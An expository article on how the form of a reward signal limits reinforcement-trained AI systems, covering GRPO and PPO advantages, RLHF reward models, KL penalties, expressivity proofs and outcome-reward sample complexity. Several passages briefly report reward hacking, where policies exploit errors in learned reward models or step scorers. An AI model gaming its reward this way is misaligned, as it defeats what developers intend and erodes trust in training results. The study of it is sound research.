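# How the form of the reward signal limits what reinforcement-trained AI systems can learn

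## Reward signals and the ways their form can differ

Reinforcement learning trains a system on scores for its own behavior. The system tries something and receives a score, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Researchers developed the method on games and simulated robots, and it is now a standard stage in making large language models. The score usually holds far less detail than the behavior. For example, a language model can write tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning and receive a single 0 or 1. Whether this limits what the system can learn depends a good deal on what "limit" means.

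A system's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions. In current systems this is a neural network that gives a probability for each possible action. An *attempt* is one complete run at a task. A *reward* is a number that arrives during or after the attempt, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, Murphy (2025) defines the aim of training as finding the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over many attempts. For a language model, the attempt starts from a prompt, each action is one token, and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far.

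### How a score changes the model

Language-model training mostly uses policy gradient methods. For any action the policy took, calculus gives the direction in which to move the network's parameters $\theta$ so that this action becomes more likely in the same situation. The algorithm moves them that way if the attempt went well and the opposite way if it went badly. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, builds most of the methods in use on one expression, which for a single attempt of $H$ steps comes to

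$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction just described, and $A_t$ is the *advantage*, meaning how much better the outcome was than some baseline. The raw return could also serve as the weight, but the updates would be very noisy. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action reduces the noise and leaves the average update unchanged. The reward enters only as a multiplier, and the directions come from actions the policy took, so nothing in the formula points to a better action that it did not try.

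Methods differ in where the baseline comes from. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict the return from each token onward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops that network and compares several attempts at the same question with each other:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

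Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and gets two right (reward 1) and six wrong (reward 0). The mean is 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 for each right attempt and 0.0625 for each wrong one. They average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. (This divides by eight inside the standard deviation, as *Dr. MAS* (2026), a paper on training teams of language models, writes it out. Dividing by seven makes both advantages slightly smaller.)

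Every token of an attempt then receives that attempt's advantage. If a correct attempt contains a mistake at token 1,200 that the model later fixes, the mistake still gets +1.73. If an incorrect attempt is sound until its last line, all the sound steps get −0.58. Training favors useful steps only because, over many attempts, they appear more often in the correct ones. Working out which steps caused the score is the problem of *credit assignment*, and *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) attributes much of its difficulty in text generation to scores that arrive only after the whole text.

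The size of the push depends on how rare success is. With a fraction $p$ of the group right, the advantages work out to $+\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, so one success in eight earns +2.65. Whether this is desirable is a matter of dispute. Lambert reports a proposal to drop the division by the standard deviation, because it gives extra weight to questions that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. The price is less weight on hard questions with a single success, which may be the ones most worth learning from. (If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero.)

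### Where the scores come from

Human comparisons are a common source of reward signals. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. They fitted a reward function to the answers and trained the policy on that function's output. Humans judged less than 1% of the system's interactions. The paper likens the fitted scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

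*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes the version for language. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote example answers, on which OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3. Labelers then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt; nine answers yield 36 pairs. From these pairs a second network, the *reward model*, learned to output one number $r(x,y)$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, under the assumption that

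$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 1 between two answers' scores means that labelers should prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would fit the data equally well. OpenAI set the zero point by hand so that the labelers' own example answers averaged 0. PPO then trained the policy to get high scores. The labels were noisy, since labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

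The other common source of reward is an automatic check, which produces a *verifiable reward*. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by checking its final answers in mathematics against known solutions and running its programs against test cases. DeepSeek gave equal weight to a second reward for putting the reasoning between the proper tags. Over training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek didn't use a learned reward model for reasoning because it had found that large-scale training leads policies to exploit such models' errors, a failure known as *reward hacking*.

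Many systems mix the sources. The full DeepSeek-R1 combined its automatic checks with a helpfulness model trained on 66,000 pairs judged by another language model, a safety model trained on 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe, and a reward for the share of words in the right language. It added together the rewards that applied to each prompt. The preference-based rewards were used for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer use could bring reward hacking back. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists another source, a language model judge that produces the score directly.

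### The KL penalty

Training on an imperfect score can push a model into odd territory. Lambert mentions repeated text, sudden switches of language, and readable mathematics with wildly wrong answers. The usual restraint is a cost for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before this stage. The training objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

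where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average, over the new policy's own outputs, of the log of how much more probable each output is now than under the reference. It is zero when the two policies match and grows large when the new policy favors text that the reference would almost never write.

The best policy for this objective gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. For a 0-or-1 reward, this multiplies the odds of passing by $e^{1/\beta}$. If the reference model passes 1% of the time, the best policy passes about 7% of the time for $\beta = 0.5$ and over 99% for $\beta = 0.1$. An answer with probability zero under the reference model stays at zero for any $\beta$.

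Most training on human preferences still uses the KL penalty as of 2026, but Lambert says in *Lecture 10* of a course based on the textbook that many recipes with verifiable rewards have dropped it. He gives GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as examples among models that use tools. His explanation is that an automatic check leaves a policy much less room for exploitation than a learned reward model does. A limit that holds only under a KL penalty therefore need not hold for systems trained without one.

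### How the form can vary

Reward signals can differ in how often they come. An outcome reward is one score for the whole attempt, and a process reward is a score for each step. *DeepSeekMath* includes a process version of GRPO in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards from its own step onward. If three steps have normalized rewards of +1, −1 and +0.5, their tokens get advantages of +0.5, −0.5 and +0.5, so only the tokens in the bad step get a negative advantage.

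Reward signals can differ in how many numbers they contain. InstructGPT's labelers could record a quality rating from 1 to 7 and several yes-or-no judgments, such as whether an answer gave harmful advice, but the policy trained on one number. Adding separate scores together fixes how much of one quality makes up for a lack of another. If correctness and format are worth one point each, a right answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format both score one point.

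A reward signal can be absolute, like a test result for one answer, or comparative, like a preference between two answers. The training algorithm can turn an absolute reward into a comparative one. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same update as rewards of 50 and 90.

A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, while other rewards can also depend on history. Murphy illustrates the limits of Markov rewards with the instruction "shear the sheep to obtain wool" in Minecraft, where a single video frame seldom shows whether the player has done it. The system in this example instead used a reward computed from a sequence of recent frames. This limitation matters less for language models, because the state already contains all the text so far. It still matters when the goal spans several attempts, such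 as giving a different answer each time.

A reward can be binary or graded. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) trains models to produce a target sequence using two rewards. One is 1 if the sequence appears and 0 otherwise, and the other is based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes that separate the output from the target. The paper calls the second reward "dense", although it also arrives only once, at the end. Other papers use "dense" for rewards given at every step. Grading a reward and giving it at every step are separate changes, and evidence for one doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

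### Four meanings of "limit"

The strictest kind of limit is one of *expression*, where no reward of the given form makes the wanted behavior the best one. Suppose a parent pays a fixed price for each household chore and wants the child to do a different one every day. No set of prices achieves this, because the child earns the most by doing the best-paid chore every day, and if all the prices are equal, repeating yesterday's chore pays as well as switching. The reward hypothesis, which holds that maximizing a single summed number can capture any goal, is a claim about expression.

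A goal can be expressible but not recoverable from the data. If the judge at a baking contest announces only which of two cakes is better, the organizers will eventually know the full ranking, but they won't learn whether the winning cake was good or just the least bad.

The *number of attempts* needed to learn from a reward signal is a matter of degree. A padlock with three ten-digit dials that only opens or stays shut can take 1,000 tries. If each dial clicked at its correct digit, 30 would be enough. The goal is the same, and persistent trial and error reaches it in both cases.

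The last sense is *reach from the starting model*. A teacher who only grades what pupils hand in can greatly improve their English essays, but cannot teach them Finnish if nobody ever hands in any Finnish. In practice, reach also depends on how many attempts training can sample. If one attempt in a million passes, only about one in 62,500 groups of 16 attempts contains a success. More sampling would in principle find enough successes to learn from, but the number of attempts needed puts them effectively out of reach for most training budgets.

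Different senses of "limit" call for different evidence. Only a proof can establish a limit on what a form of reward can express, because only a proof covers every possible reward of that form. But proofs assume idealized settings, and a theorem that learning takes an enormous number of attempts usually concerns the worst task in some class, which may be very different from the tasks people care about. Estimates of information content help show how much training is needed. A pass-or-fail mark carries at most one bit, so eight attempts yield at most eight bits, but this doesn't establish how many bits the model still needs or whether the algorithm uses the ones it gets.

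In small tasks with a known best policy, an experimenter can change only the form of the reward and measure how far the trained agent falls short of that policy. These tasks are well suited to testing whether an agent can recover the best policy and how much training it needs. The agents usually start from random parameters, so the results are of little use for judging what training can add to a model that already knows a lot. Language-model experiments can test this directly by comparing a trained model with its base, though a failure shows only that one method failed within one training budget. A single success in a frontier system is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible, but it is weak evidence about the cause, because developers tend to change the data, the computing power and the reward all at once.

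### Wrong form and wrong content

A reward can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. Murphy retells the story of an Indian town where the government paid a bounty for cobra heads and people began breeding cobras. Paying daily instead of monthly, or by the length of the snake, would have changed the form of the reward, but people could still have earned it by breeding cobras.

One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine unlimited attempts and a perfect optimizer. A correct but sparse reward (zero at almost every step) then leads to the right behavior, and a reward with the wrong content leads to the wrong behavior more reliably than before. Limits of expression also remain under these conditions, so separating them from wrong content takes a second test, which is whether some other reward of the same form would have worked. One plausibly would have for the cobras, such as a payment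 tied to how few live snakes inspectors found, but none would have for the chores.

Attempts to fix the form of a reward often change which behavior it rewards. In Murphy's example, a soccer-playing agent gets a bonus for touching the ball, meant to guide it toward scoring, and may learn to touch the ball over and over. A known fix is to define a function $\Phi$ of the state and base the bonus on its change, $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later rewards. If $\gamma = 1$ and $\Phi$ is 1 during contact with the ball and 0 otherwise, the agent gets a point when it gains contact and loses a point when it loses contact, so repeating the cycle adds no net reward.

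Step-by-step scores for reasoning raise the same difficulty, and it is harder to resolve. *VeriGate* (2026), which tries to combine step scores with a final check, notes that the check is reliable but sparse, while the step scores come from a learned model that can be biased or exploited by the policy. An experiment that replaces the final check with a learned step scorer changes both the form and the content of the reward signal, so if the result is worse, the experiment alone cannot show which change caused it.

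## Proofs about which goals a scalar reward can express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be "well thought of" as maximizing the expected sum of a single number that an agent receives over time. Taha dates the hypothesis to 2004 in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. The phrase "well thought of" is vague, and most of the later proofs begin by giving it a precise meaning.

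### The dispute over a single number

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton claimed that maximizing reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that researchers associate with intelligence. Their best argument is that maximizing even a simple reward takes many abilities in a rich environment. Suppose an agent gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect a great many, it may have to recognize pebbles, find beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help and perhaps found a company. Silver and his colleagues see no need for special methods to handle several objectives. They argue that one number can already represent a weighted combination of objectives or an aversion to risk, and that a solution to the general problem also solves the special cases.

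*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues that lists of rewards, not single rewards, are the general case, because a single reward is a list with one entry. Its strongest argument is that maximizing a weighted sum can never select some trade-offs. Suppose a taxi can drive in three ways, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and comfort. With weight $w$ on speed and $1-w$ on comfort, the totals are $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so no weighting selects the balanced ride.

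But a single number can select it. If the reward for each trip is the lower of its two scores, the three rides get rewards of 0, 0 and 4. The example therefore counts against weighted sums, but much less against scalar rewards in general. Speed and comfort build up over the trip, so the lower score is known only at the end, and calculating a reward at each step requires tracking both totals. The biological evidence has a similar limit. Vamplew and colleagues point out that hunger, thirst and pain matter to an animal to different degrees at different times. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), though critical of the reward hypothesis, accepts that a fixed function can combine many drives into one number and that the state can include weights that change with context.

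The two sides partly address different questions. The pebble story makes it plausible that pursuing one reward can require many abilities, but it doesn't show that every goal can be expressed as a reward. Vamplew and colleagues also give practical reasons for keeping objectives separate, such as faster adaptation when priorities change, and these reasons would hold even if the reward hypothesis were true.

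### Two choices that must match

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied what tasks a Markov reward, one that depends only on the current step, can express in environments with finitely many states. A designer can describe a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). A reward expresses the task if the returns it produces fit the description. For each kind of description, they proved that some environments contain tasks that no Markov reward expresses.

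A small case shows why. An agent chooses left (L) or right (R), moves to a second state, and chooses again. The task is to make the same choice twice, and the second state doesn't record the first choice. Write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the rewards at the two steps. Since LL must beat LR,

$$r_1(L) + r_2(L) > r_1(L) + r_2(R), \quad\text{so}\quad r_2(L) > r_2(R).$$

Since RR must beat RL,

$$r_1(R) + r_2(R) > r_1(R) + r_2(L), \quad\text{so}\quad r_2(R) > r_2(L).$$

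No pair of numbers satisfies both. Discounting the second reward doesn't help, because it shrinks $r_2(L)$ and $r_2(R)$ by the same factor.

The agent can still learn to match its choices, because a reward of one point for every L makes LL the only best policy. But the designer can't write a reward that accepts both LL and RR while rejecting the mixed pairs. Abel and colleagues give a similar example in a grid world where the state is the agent's position. No Markov reward there makes the four policies of always going up, down, left or right better than all the others.

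Some tasks become expressible if acceptable policies may differ in return. Suppose the agent must choose L at least once, so that only RR is unacceptable. If LL, LR and RL must all earn the same return, RR must earn it too. If their returns may differ, a reward of one point per L gives LL 2 points, LR and RL 1 each, and RR 0. The matching task still cannot be expressed, because the returns of LL and RR always have the same sum as those of LR and RL.

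Abel and colleagues also found an efficient test for whether a reward can express a given task. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for taking that action in that state multiplied by the expected (discounted) number of times the policy does so. These counts don't depend on the reward, so each requirement that one policy beat another is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard method for such problems, can look for rewards that satisfy all the inequalities with the largest possible margin. If that margin is positive, the algorithm returns the rewards; otherwise, no suitable rewards exist. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm only has to compare them with policies that differ from one of them in a single action.

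Abel and colleagues applied this test to 200 random tasks in each of many settings, using small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks were inexpressible, and their share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks are therefore not rare exceptions, but a random set of policies is an unusual goal, so these experiments are poor evidence of how often a real designer would encounter an inexpressible task.

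### Conditions under which a reward exists

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, came at the question from the other side and asked which goals do have a reward. They treat a goal as a designer's preferences between probability distributions over histories, where a history is everything that happens in an attempt. Four of their conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

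- Completeness: given any two distributions, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, which rules out cycles.
- Independence: mixing the same third option into both A and B, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one the designer prefers.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

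These conditions hold exactly when there is a utility $u$ for each history such that the designer always prefers the distribution with the higher average utility. But $u$ scores whole histories. To split it into rewards for single steps, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*. Let $t$ be a single step, and let $t \cdot A$ mean that step followed by A. In terms of utilities, the condition is

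$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big], \qquad 0 \le \gamma(t) \le 1.$$

Putting the same step in front of two futures may shrink the gap between them but can't reverse it. Another way to picture the case $\gamma(t) = 1$ is that a fair coin will decide which of two histories happens, and one of them must begin with an extra step, such as an hour's wait. The designer has to be indifferent about which history gets the wait, even if one is much better than the other.

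Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, captures the designer's preferences if and only if all five conditions hold. They also published a version of the proof that a computer can check. The matching task fails the fifth condition because L is the better continuation after a first L and R is the better one after a first R, so changing the first step reverses the order of the continuations.

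Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, separate two assumptions that are easy to run together. One is that the past never changes the ranking of possible futures, which they call memorylessness. Added to the four classical conditions, it gives

$$u(t \cdot \tau) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is whatever follows step $t$ and $m(t)$ is a positive multiplier. Each step then needs two numbers. Getting down to a plain sum, with every $m(t) = 1$, takes a stronger assumption called additivity. Imagine a race series in which a runner who takes a forbidden shortcut loses half of all later prize money. More prize money is still better than less, so memorylessness holds. But the cost of the shortcut depends on what the runner goes on to win, and no fixed penalty for it gives the right total in every case.

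How much these theorems limit real goals depends on whether those goals meet the conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) notes that completeness leaves no room for values that a person regards as incomparable, such as happiness and justice. Independence rules out some attitudes to risk, as well as limits on averages. For example, a delivery firm might want the highest profit it can get with average damage of at most 1 per day. Driving fast earns 10 per day and causes damage of 2, driving slowly earns 4 with no damage, and staying parked earns nothing with no damage. Fast driving breaks the limit, so the firm prefers slow driving. But if each option is mixed equally with staying parked, driving fast on half the days earns 5 on average with average damage of 1, which is within the limit, while driving slowly on half the days earns only 2. The firm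 now prefers the mix with fast driving, a reversal that independence forbids.

Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that constrained problems don't always fit their notion of a goal. The theorem still holds on that reading, but a cap on average damage is an ordinary thing for a firm to want, so it seems more natural to count it as a goal that the reward hypothesis doesn't cover.

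### Several objectives, risk and possibility

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes in more familiar terms what step-by-step rewards cannot express. Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly, because training in a complicated environment seldom finds the best policy, and the policy the designer gets therefore depends on how the reward ranks the imperfect ones. If the reward only had to make one chosen policy the best, a suitable reward would exist for any policy that picks a fixed action in each state.

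For goals that combine several expected returns, a single Markov reward provably ranks policies correctly only if the goal amounts to a fixed weighted sum of those returns. Except in trivial cases, such as when one return is the lowest under every policy, this excludes raising the lowest of several returns, meeting as many thresholds as possible, and maximizing one return once another has reached a minimum.

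A risk-averse person might prefer 5 for certain to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. One way to model this preference is to take square roots, since $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ is more than $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{11} \approx 1.66$. But an agent that earns its total in steps can't receive the square root of each reward. Rewards of 9 and 16 add up to 25, whose square root is 5, but their separate square roots add up to 7. The value of the 16 should therefore depend on the 9 that came before it. Skalse and Abate proved that for discount factors of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards put all conceivable trajectories in the same order, their returns differ only by a scale factor and a constant. A Markov reward therefore can't express the square-root model or the other standard models of risk aversion. *Reward is enough* claims that a scalar reward can represent risk aversion.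 The proof contradicts this claim if the reward must be Markov, but the claim is correct if the agent instead receives the square root of its total at the end.

Some goals concern what an agent could do. For example, an agent can satisfy "You should always be able to return to the start" without ever returning. In a single known environment, a designer can list the states from which the agent can't return and penalize them. Skalse and Abate proved that no single reward does this in every environment. They regard the list as a poor substitute, because the point of reinforcement learning is to work in environments that the designer doesn't fully understand. Their objection is fair, but it concerns what designers know, since a suitable reward does exist for each environment.

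A goal can be trainable even if no fixed reward expresses it. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for many of the goals they discuss, and suggest a general approach for any smooth function of several expected returns. A policy gradient method can follow the slope of that function, which in effect trains the policy on a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that change as the policy improves.

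### Harms that no gain can outweigh

Vamplew and colleagues' other example of a goal with no scalar form is a *lexicographic* ordering, in which a lower-priority objective counts only when the higher-priority ones are tied. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, show how such an ordering can arise from a single assumption about safety. Suppose one outcome is so bad that no benefit justifies even a tiny increase in its probability. Then no gamble between a good outcome and the disaster is exactly as good as a mediocre but safe outcome, so continuity fails. If the other conditions hold, and continuity still holds among safe outcomes, the designer's preferences need a utility with two parts, first the negative of the probability of disaster and then the expected utility of the safe outcomes.

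In lexicographic problems with suitable discounting, there is still a best policy that takes the same action every time it reaches a given state. When a problem limits an average, there can be no such policy. For example, the delivery firm does best by driving fast on half its days and slowly on the other half.

A large penalty can often imitate the strict ordering. Suppose there are finitely many policies, their ordinary returns differ by at most 100, and their disaster probabilities, where they differ at all, differ by at least 0.001. Any penalty above 100,000 then ranks them correctly. Smaller differences in disaster probability require a larger penalty, and a neural network can change its probabilities by arbitrarily small amounts, so no finite penalty works in every case. The strict ordering may not be desirable, though, because an agent that followed it would give up any amount of usefulness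 to lower the risk of disaster from one in a trillion to one in two trillion. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals without any trade-offs may be uncommon in practice and that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, put these results in a common framework by treating kinds of reward as languages. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the ranking of policies it helps produce. Two different reward functions can therefore mean the same thing. For example, adding a bonus based on changes in a function of the state leaves the meaning unchanged. In their comparison, risk-sensitive, constrained and lexicographic goals are more expressive than Markov rewards. But Markov rewards have the advantage of suiting dynamic programming, a family of methods that computes the value of a state from the values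 of the states that can follow it. Many learning algorithms rely on these methods.

### Giving the reward a memory

The obvious reply to the matching task is to let the reward depend on the history. Bowling and colleagues show that this makes the fifth condition unnecessary. If $h$ is the history so far and $t$ is the next step, define

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

The reward at each step is the change in utility that the step causes. These rewards add up to the utility of the final history minus that of the empty one, so any goal that meets the four classical conditions can be expressed as a reward. In the matching task, the agent gets one point at the second step if its choices agree.

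This makes the goals expressible but harder to learn. With two actions per step, there are over a billion possible histories after 30 steps, and an agent that treats each one as a separate state will almost never see the same one twice. Abel and colleagues gave this difficulty as a reason for studying Markov rewards.

A *reward machine* is a small automaton that changes state when certain events happen and determines the reward. Its state records only as much of the past as the goal requires. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, use the example of an agent that must find equipment, then dig up ore, then take it to a market. The machine enters one state when the agent has the equipment and another when the agent has gold or platinum. At the market, the reward is 1 for gold or 1.1 for platinum. Ore collected without equipment earns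 no reward. If the agent's state includes the machine's state, the reward is Markov again and ordinary algorithms apply. The matching task needs a machine that records only whether the first choice was L or R.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains that reward machines are exactly as expressive as regular expressions, the patterns used in text search, and that they can't express goals about infinite sequences, such as visiting a charging station again and again forever. Because their memory is finite, no single machine can check whether brackets match at every possible depth of nesting. Ordinary reward machines also assume noise-free rewards. Corazza and colleagues replace the fixed rewards with probability distributions and prove that two such machines lead to the same best policy whenever their expected rewards agree.

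A cruder reply is to reward the desired policy directly. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh observe that if the goal is a particular policy with one right action in each state, the hypothesis is trivially true, because the designer can give a reward of +1 for the right action and −1 for any other. But the designer then has to know the right action in every state, and the agent could just copy those actions. The reward also ranks other policies badly because it penalizes all wrong actions equally, so a self-driving car would lose the same two points for signaling late as for steering off a bridge.

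### Scoring a whole transcript

Most of the Markov restriction disappears for language models because their state includes all the text so far. Once two transcripts differ, they never reach the same state again, so the possible transcripts form a tree with a separate path to each finished text. Skalse and Abate note that their theorem on risk doesn't apply to trajectories in a tree-shaped environment, where a designer can transform the return in any way. They set this case aside because building the reward would take detailed knowledge of the environment. That objection is much weaker for transcripts, since the scorer can read the finished text.

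Any function $u(x, y)$ of a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ can then serve as the reward, with zero at every token except the last. Consistent spelling is a practical example of the matching task. An essay may use British or American spelling but shouldn't mix them. Scores for single words without their context can't express this rule, but a score for the whole essay can. The same is true of goals such as maximizing the lower of two quality scores or the square root of a total. A model that uses tools may also do things that the transcript doesn't record, such as deleting a file without mentioning it. A scorer that inspects the files can take such changes into account, and Bowling and colleagues' theorem allows for a designer who observes more than the agent.

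### Expected reward is linear

A score for one attempt still can't express goals about how the model should spread its answers over many attempts. The expected reward on a prompt is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y),$$

an average of the scores, weighted by the policy's output probabilities. It is linear in those probabilities. Suppose a user asks a model to flip a coin, and the model should answer "heads" half the time. If $p$ is its probability of answering "heads", then

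$$J = p\, r(\text{heads}) + (1-p)\, r(\text{tails}).$$

The average score is a straight line when plotted against $p$, the probability of answering "heads". If the line slopes up, the best policy always answers "heads", and if it slopes down, the best policy always answers "tails". If it is flat, every value of $p$ is equally good, so no choice of scores makes $p = 0.5$ the only best policy. The same holds for any number of answers, because an average can't exceed the highest score in it. A flat reward allows an even spread but doesn't keep the model there, which is one reason loss of variety is a concern with binary rewards.

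More elaborate ways of judging a single attempt have the same limit. Linear temporal logic, for example, can state rules such as "the alarm must sound until someone answers", but *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the value of a policy under such a rule as an expected value over trajectories, which is again an average.

Limits on averages pose the same difficulty. The delivery firm's best plan, fast on half the days and slow on the rest, earns 7 with damage of 1. Suppose the firm charges its drivers a price $\lambda$ for each unit of damage. Fast driving is then worth $10 - 2\lambda$ and slow driving 4. No price makes the firm's plan the only optimal policy. Below a price of 3, driving fast every day is best, and above 3, driving slowly every day is best. At exactly 3 both are worth 4, so the plan ties with every other mixture,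 including driving fast every day, which does twice the permitted damage.

To specify a particular spread, the designer has to add a term that isn't linear in the policy's probabilities. The KL penalty is such a term, since it grows increasingly fast as the policy moves away from the reference model. It gives a single best policy with a definite spread, but that spread depends on the reference model. If the reference model answers "heads" 70% of the time and both answers score the same, the best policy also answers "heads" 70% of the time. To lower this to 50%, "tails" must score about $0.85\beta$ more than "heads", where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The designer therefore has to know the reference model's bias to correct it.

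Another option is to score several attempts together. Suppose a model choosing between two answers gives one of them with probability $p$. If it answers twice, independently, and earns 1 when the answers differ, its expected reward is $2p(1-p)$. This is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer and peaks at 0.5 only when $p = 0.5$. The reward is still a single number, assigned to the pair of attempts.

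## Proofs about the cost of scoring only the whole attempt

Scoring only the finished attempt lets a designer express many goals that step-by-step rewards can't, but it gives the learner one number per attempt instead of one for each of the $H$ steps. Several recent proofs bound how many more attempts the learner then needs to find a policy whose expected return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The increase can be as small as a factor of about $H$, or it can double with each added step, depending mostly on how the outcome combines the steps and on what the data contain.

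### Coverage

A learner can't evaluate actions that never appear in its data. *Coverage* measures how well the data include what a good policy would do. Suppose an old policy $\mu$ collected the data and the learner is looking for a better policy $\pi$. Coverage has a version for single steps and a version for whole attempts $\tau$:

$$C_{\text{step}} = \max_{t,s,a}\frac{\Pr_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)}{\Pr_\mu(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)}, \qquad C_{\text{whole}} = \max_{\tau}\frac{\Pr_\pi(\tau)}{\Pr_\mu(\tau)}$$

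The learner needs less data when these numbers are low. If $\pi$ always takes an action that $\mu$ takes in one attempt out of 50, the ratio for that action is 50, and the learner needs a correspondingly large dataset to judge it. $C_{\text{whole}}$ is never smaller than $C_{\text{step}}$ and can be exponentially larger.

A machine has 20 steps, with one right button and one wrong button at each step. The state is the step number. If the data come from random presses, the right button at any given step appears in half of the attempts on average, so $C_{\text{step}} = 2$. The full correct sequence appears on average once in $2^{20}$ attempts, so $C_{\text{whole}} = 1{,}048{,}576$. Much of the theory concerns which of these two numbers determines how much data learning from outcome rewards requires.

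### Outcomes that are sums

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that step coverage is enough if the outcome is the sum of hidden step rewards. Researchers had usually assumed that whole-attempt coverage determines how much data is needed. Their method splits a dataset of scored attempts in two. On one half, it fits a reward for each state and action so that the fitted rewards in an attempt add up to its recorded total, much as someone could work out menu prices from many restaurant bills that show only totals. It then uses the fitted rewards to label the steps in the other half, which can be used by any algorithm designed for step rewards.

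When total returns lie between 0 and 1, the fitted rewards misjudge the value of a policy by at most an amount of order

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{step}}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. An error of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes a number of attempts proportional to $H^3 C_{\text{step}}/\varepsilon^2$. This grows with the length of the task, but only polynomially.

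The button machine shows why totals can be informative. Suppose each right press earns one point and the learner sees only the total. Random attempts with the right press at step 7 average 10.5 points, and the rest average 9.5. The other 19 presses make individual totals vary with a standard deviation of about 2.2, but with 200 attempts in each group, the one-point difference is more than four times its standard error. The learner can use the same 400 attempts to find the right press at each of the other 19 steps.

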